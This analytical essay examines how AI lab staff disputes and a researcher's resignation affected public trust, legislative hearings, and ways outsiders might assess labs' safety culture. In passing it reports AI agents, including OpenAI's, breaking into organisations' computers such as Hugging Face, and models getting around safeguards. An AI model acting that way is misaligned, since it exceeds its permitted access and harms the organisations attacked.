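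The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay and about two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Those events probably hastened it. The staff disputes influenced it less directly, if at all. Former employees had been calling for outside oversight since 2024, so the idea was already familiar when the companies had a strong reason to accept some oversight.

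## Have the disputes changed public trust?

Most Americans distrusted AI companies before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and polls have moved little since. His resignation is probably the best test of whether a dispute can change public opinion, because few other disputes reached so many people. But AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers that summer, so even a clear shift in the polls would have more than one possible cause.

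### What people thought before September

Gallup and Bentley University have asked the same question every year since 2023: "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives the wording. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults answered "a lot" or "some" in 2026, down from 31% in 2025. Trust had risen over the previous two years, even though OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and the company's exit agreements became public in that time. Most people may not have heard about those disputes. The question also covers every business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so it measures trust in the labs only roughly.

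Few polls name the labs. In May 2026 the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google led with 10%, and 59% chose none of them or were unsure, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all had more critics than admirers, by 20 to 42 percentage points. (Veleonis is a consultancy that advises leaders on public opinion, so it benefits if companies think they have a problem with it.)

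Polls disagree about which leaders people trust least. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. About 76% did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly on AI and around 70% did not trust Sam Altman, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. Among voters polled by co/efficient, however, Altman was less popular than Amodei, with a net rating of −51 compared with −33. The CNBC figures for Microsoft's Satya Nadella, 35% trust and 65% distrust, add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents could not say they were unsure. If so, some of those counted as distrusting Amodei may never have heard of him.

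Americans more clearly oppose letting companies regulate themselves. Only 16% told Gallup in another survey that each company should be able to write its own rules. In July 2026, 43% of 1,690 adults thought industry-drafted regulations would mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they would mainly protect the public (Verasight, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025) had already found that people thought businesses were not doing enough.

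Amodei wrote in August that AI faced "fundamentally a crisis of trust" whose causes went back decades, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). That explanation suits a chief executive because it spreads the blame widely, but the timing partly supports him. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, before most of the disputes at the labs, according to Pew figures in IPS Journal's *Tech’s own goal*.

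### Before and after Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September. His post had nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026), and Mills put the total at over 115 million the next day. One person can view a post several times, so it had fewer readers than views. News outlets in Turkey, India and Pakistan also covered the post.

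The table shows five questions that pollsters have repeated. Two of the results come from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which interviewed about 1,300 people twice. Quinnipiac's March figure is from Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and its autumn figure is from El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

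| Poll | What respondents said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (17–20 September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (autumn 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
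| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Gallup | They trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

Only the first two comparisons use polls from both before and after Coxon's resignation, and they point in opposite directions. The Reuters/Ipsos rise could be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference between them is about 4 points. Quinnipiac's fall of 2 points is also small. The largest change in the table, Gallup's 8-point rise in people who see more harm than good, happened before the resignation.

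The first two questions were not about trust in companies, but both pollsters did ask about companies in the autumn. 73% told Reuters/Ipsos they worried that AI firms had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the firms' leaders. Both figures are high, but neither can be compared with an earlier answer to the same question. No pollster appears to have asked the same people about a named lab before and after the resignation.

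### Why the break-ins confuse the comparison

A lot happened between the two Reuters/Ipsos polls besides Coxon's post. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some training after incidents involving its own models. By 10 September the Senate was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. About 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about companies wanting a slowdown. Someone who became more worried that month could have been reacting to any of these events.

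The effects may also depend on each other. Coxon's thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduced in Turkish, described the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot. Readers who already knew that AI agents had broken into a real company probably found his fears easier to believe. The same thread might have persuaded fewer people a year earlier. If so, it had no separate effect that even the best polling could measure.

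A survey experiment could give better evidence, but nobody appears to have published one. A pollster could show a third of respondents the resignation post, a third an account of the break-in and a third neither, then ask them all how much they trust Anthropic and OpenAI. That would measure the effect of reading each text, but not the effect of seeing a week of headlines.

### Did anyone act differently?

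People can pay attention to a warning without losing trust in the company, and those who do lose trust may still behave as before. An accountant might read Coxon's post, decide that Anthropic is reckless, and still use Claude the next morning because her employer pays for it.

Survey data show that trust in AI and use of it are only loosely connected. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, although 76% said they trusted AI rarely or only sometimes, according to Quinnipiac figures in BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools fewer say they can trust*. Quinnipiac asked about trust in AI rather than in the companies that make it. In the Annenberg survey, by contrast, the share of people using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between late winter and summer 2026, while their expectations of its impact barely changed.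 The fall was steepest among 18- to 29-year-olds, from 25% to 14%, so student holidays may explain part of it. The interviews ended on 19 July, before OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

Neither survey covers the months after Coxon resigned. Anthropic's results for the last quarter of 2026 will be the first for a full quarter since then, and might show whether business customers left. A dispute can also attract customers, as when Claude topped the US app charts after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

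The disputes do not seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic was still private in September, so it had no public share price in the week of the post. On 19 November, while Coxon and more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters, the shares opened 34% above the listing price. Nolan puts the company's closing value that day at about $1.76 trillion. It had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, and press reports linked one of the falls to fears of insider selling. But by 4 December the shares had risen to $126, above their first-day opening price, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie*.

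There is almost no evidence about recruitment, because no lab appears to have published how many people applied or turned down offers that autumn. At least two of Coxon's colleagues agreed with much of what he said but did not leave with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another researcher there, wrote that concern tends to increase with seniority.

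Voters may have acted on their worries. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of those in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in the November midterms. But the question combined two issues, and some people oppose data centres because of their noise and their use of electricity and water. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to a new data centre nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, again before Coxon's post. Local building projects seem to have changed opinion more than any dispute inside a lab.

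### Can a warning be an advertisement?

Sceptics argue that when a company calls its product dangerous, it is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. They say talk of extinction helps a lab raise money and draws attention away from less flattering problems, such as mistakes or lost jobs.

Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to his thread, executives and senior researchers use milder words in the press than in private, to sound reasonable. He also told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", since none of his equity there had vested.

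His lost equity is good evidence that he was sincere, and the slowdown he wanted would probably have reduced the value of his OpenAI shares too. But a warning can make a product sound just as powerful whether or not it is sincere.

The sceptical argument fits current staff better. Senior employees usually own the most equity, so if Marks is right that they are also the most worried, it is hard to separate their fears from their financial interests. They may know more about the danger, or a belief that AI will be enormously powerful may have led them both to join early and to worry. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reports, and investors bought the shares anyway. But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic did not necessarily include the warning to impress anyone.

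The marketing argument is also weak evidence of whether the warnings are true. The break-ins are better evidence, since Hugging Face had no reason to help advertise OpenAI's agents.

### From a resignation to a hearing

Politicians reacted to Coxon's post within a day. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called it "highly concerning", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, also called for action. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the debate behind one bill. That probably overstates its effect, because Cruz and Sanders were each already working on AI legislation. Representative Ted Lieu was more candid, calling the post "exhibit number 739" for a bill he already supported.

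Coxon does not appear to have testified to Congress, but on 30 September the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo spoke to a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley. His main claim, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), was that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to automate AI research itself, and he guessed that they had a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. If they do, he expects groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the thousand or so that attacked Hugging Face. He had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so he spoke more as a forecaster than as a witness to its current work. He also put a current employee's view on the Senate's record by quoting a statement by the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam.

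Coxon testified on 5 October at a New York City Council hearing that lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). He said that losing control of AI was more likely than not on the current path. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined remotely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Council Speaker Julie Menin warned that she could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not appear, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce its subpoena (The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*).

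Menin asked each company to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that she didn't know, and that a chance of 1%, 10% or 20% would be equally unacceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The size of the risk matters to a council deciding how much to restrict a company, though Dwyer had a point that nobody can calculate it reliably. OpenAI was also still training models, even though Dwyer had called a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable.

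The hearing gave insiders a platform more than it changed the Council's plans. Menin told reporters before it began that self-regulation would not work and that the Council needed to pass its bills. One bill would give whistleblowers part of any fine an AI company paid after they reported the company. Coxon was less enthusiastic about the idea of a "kill switch" for rogue systems, which he said might help for a while but could not replace a slowdown. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) gives the recent break-ins as the background to the hearing, so here too the resignation was only one of the causes.

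Insiders may have more influence in 2027. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January, which will give them the power to issue subpoenas. A committee could then demand the kind of documents that House Democrats could only request from OpenAI in October. But safety at the labs will have to compete with other issues for attention. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists planned inquiries, and recent entries concern Nvidia's chips reaching China, Google's products in schools and the technology that immigration authorities buy. Passing new laws will be even harder, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), because Congress moves slowly and Donald Trump resists anything that might hold the industry back.

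## How can outsiders judge a lab's safety culture?

Most public evidence about safety culture at the labs comes from former employees, unnamed employees and the companies themselves. People who resign in protest aren't typical of their colleagues, and those who stay may have equity to protect. Readers can't check what an anonymous source saw, and they don't know how many other employees told the reporter that everything was fine. Companies choose what to release, as OpenAI did with the WilmerHale review.

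### If five people out of fifty resign

Suppose a lab has 50 safety staff and five of them resign in protest over a launch. At least 10% of the team had serious doubts. We can't work out the true share from the resignations alone, because it depends on how willing worried people are to quit. If half of them would, ten people were worried and five are still there, but if only one in eight would, 40 were worried and 35 are still there.

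Five departures from a lab may be weaker evidence than they seem. If the five people worked on one project and discussed it every day, they may all be relying on the same test result, and one mistake could explain all five departures. Accounts of different incidents from five people on different teams are much stronger evidence. A dated email about a skipped test is useful even if the person who kept it is unusual.

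Resignations can make a team look healthier even if nothing at the lab has improved. Suppose 20 people on a team of 50 are worried about safety, and five of them resign. The share of worried staff in an anonymous survey would fall from 40% to 33% (15 of 45).

### What other industries do

Airlines, hospitals and oil companies survey their staff anonymously, asking, for example, whether managers would support someone who stopped an unsafe job. A survey can reach people who would never talk to a journalist. But staff have to believe it is anonymous, and that is hard to believe in a team of six whose manager sees the team's average.

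Aviation also has a confidential system for reporting near misses, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes that could have caused an accident, and NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The number of reports is hard to interpret because it rises both when flying gets more dangerous and when pilots become more honest.

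In the nuclear industry, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends outside teams to assess safety culture. They use questionnaires, interviews, documents and observation, so they can compare a manager's account of a plant with what its operators do. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, suggests that AI companies could have to pass similar independent assessments of areas such as risk reporting and the resources given to safety.

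Safety survey scores weakly predict accidents. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about −0.24 between how staff rated safety at their organisation and later injuries. If we knew only whether a workplace's survey score was in the better or worse half, we would correctly guess whether its injury rate was in the better or worse half roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between injuries and later safety ratings was slightly stronger, at about −0.29, so staff also seem to rate safety lower after people get hurt. Staff views of management's commitment to safety were the most reliable predictor of injuries.

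These figures cover ordinary workplace injuries. Disasters are too rare for anyone to calculate a similar correlation, and AI labs have had even fewer.

A good survey is also useless if managers ignore it. Consultants surveyed and interviewed workers at BP's Texas City refinery in late 2004 and reported an exceptional fear of catastrophic accidents. About two months after their report, in 2005, there was an explosion at the refinery.

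### What investigators found at NASA and Boeing

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had hit its left wing during launch, and NASA had seen the strike on film the next day. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board investigated for almost seven months, examined more than 30,000 documents and held over 200 formal interviews. It found that engineers had made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and that managers had not obtained any. One engineer wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads.

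The Board also found that managers expected engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA's usual rule was to prove it was safe. Managers had received a screensaver that counted down to a space station deadline a year away. The Board thought NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had.

In January 2003, an outsider could have read NASA's safety rules and seen that it employed many safety staff, but could not have seen an email that an employee wrote and did not send. Counting resignations would not have identified that employee either.

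Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture after two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA's expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews. In February 2024 it reported a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety, and found that employees doubted whether they could report problems without retaliation. Some Boeing engineers check aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The panel found that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings, a kind of pressure that a public safety policy wouldn't reveal.

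The panel had been working for most of a year when a door plug blew out of a 737 Max in January 2024, but it was not investigating the factory fault behind that accident. Even with full access, a review of culture can show that a company is likely to make mistakes without identifying the next one.

### The AI Safety Index

Nobody has had comparable access to a whole AI lab. The best-known public rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. The Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about and could weight the indicators as they liked, and the Institute averaged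 their grades.

The area closest to culture is governance and accountability, which includes company structure, whistleblowing policies and each company's record of handling dissent.

| Lab | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | 5.6 |
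| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | 1.0 |

The overall grades are a poor measure of culture because they also cover things like watermarks and performance on safety benchmarks. The letter grades exaggerate small differences too. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, though one passage of the report gives it a C+.

The Future of Life Institute admits that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. For example, it gave Google 9 out of 10 for stating in the survey that non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. A few months later, it became public that some DeepMind contracts included a lifetime ban on criticising Google. Google's answer may have been accurate, since the ban could not block a legally protected report, but the score would have misled a job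 applicant.

The record of dissent has a similar problem. It comes mostly from the press, so a company that silences its staff will have a clean record. The reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies with no reported cases, such as DeepSeek and Mistral.

Some indicators also reflect the Institute's own aims. One is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Mistral, which came last, releases models that anyone can download and modify. It told AFP that the framework did not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

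The Index's evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before the company dismissed three safety researchers. I would use the Index to compare labs' written promises and give much less weight to its judgement of their cultures.

Other ratings rely even more on companies' own words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for having a strong risk culture because its framework mentioned "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its staff, which any company could easily write whether or not it was true.

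### Asking the staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, has designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. To keep out impostors, AIWI controls how people reach the survey and asks trivial questions that only employees could answer. AIWI does not appear to have published any results.

Even a survey of real employees could mislead if unhappy staff are more likely to respond. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees are afraid to raise concerns. If half of those 200 respond, but only a tenth of the other 800 do, 56% of respondents will be afraid (100 of 180), compared with 20% of all staff. A lab could raise the response rate by giving everyone an hour of working time to fill in an outside survey, but staff might then suspect that their employer would see the answers.

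Researchers have argued for years that labs need a strong safety culture. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls it one of the most important human factors in preventing catastrophes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors look beyond written policies and judge whether a company searches for hidden weaknesses. It borrows a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" organisations, which deny problems and blame people, to "generative" ones, which look for trouble before it causes an accident.

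*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating culture as a part that a company can install to reduce risk by a predictable amount. I think that is right, and it limits what outsiders can learn from any set of numbers. A lab could hit every target below and still have a culture in which nobody wants to bring the boss bad news.

### What a lab could publish

A lab could publish how many days testers had with the final model before launch. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester was more than two weeks. A lab could improve its figure by counting from when testers received an early version, then replacing that version with a stronger one a few days before launch, so it should also publish the date of the last change. Google DeepMind told the Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing,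 but its published summary did not mention them.

The number of launches a lab has delayed on safety advice means little unless we also know how often safety staff asked for a delay. Four delays look good if staff asked for four, but not if they asked for 20. A lab can also invent an early launch date and then "delay" it, so it would need to give the planned date to an outsider beforehand. Stopping managers from discouraging the advice is harder. If safety staff learn that executives dislike recorded objections, they may object only in conversation, and the lab can then report that it followed all the formal advice it received.

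**Outcomes of internal reports.** Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. All nine companies in the Index scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, though the Institute also gave a zero when it had no information. A lab could publish how many concerns staff raised, how long it took to answer them and what it changed. But it could make those figures look better by including trivial complaints, such as reports of broken door locks. Separate figures for safety concerns would help, and so would the share of people who still worked at the lab a year after reporting a concern.

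It also matters who handles the reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. A lawyer who marks a report "resolved" may mean only that the company is unlikely to be sued.

**Staff surveys.** The Institute's benchmark for good practice is that at least 70% of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. No lab appears to have published such a figure. Readers would also need to know what share of staff answered. If 60% of staff respond and 80% of them agree, the lab can advertise 80%, although only 48% of its staff have said they feel safe. A lab could also raise the figure by running the survey just after a generous tender offer, or by asking a vaguer question, such as whether people feel "heard".

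A lab could describe its near misses, such as each time a model got around a safeguard or a team discovered that it had skipped a test. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that sharing information about risks would help other developers and could strengthen safety culture across the industry, as reporting has in aviation. A lab could cheat most easily by defining a near miss so narrowly that hardly anything counts. Journalists and regulators could make this worse by treating the lab with the most reports as the most dangerous. The quality of the descriptions and what the lab changed afterwards would be a better guide to its safety culture than the number of reports.

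An outsider with access to the original records could catch some of these tricks. Embedded evaluators might be able to if labs let them study the organisation as well as its models. They could also choose employees at random for confidential interviews, so that neither the company nor the angriest former employees decide who speaks. If an evaluator interviewed 30 random employees and none said they feared retaliation, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten employees feared it, assuming they told her the truth. They are more likely to do so if the lab never learns whom she interviewed.
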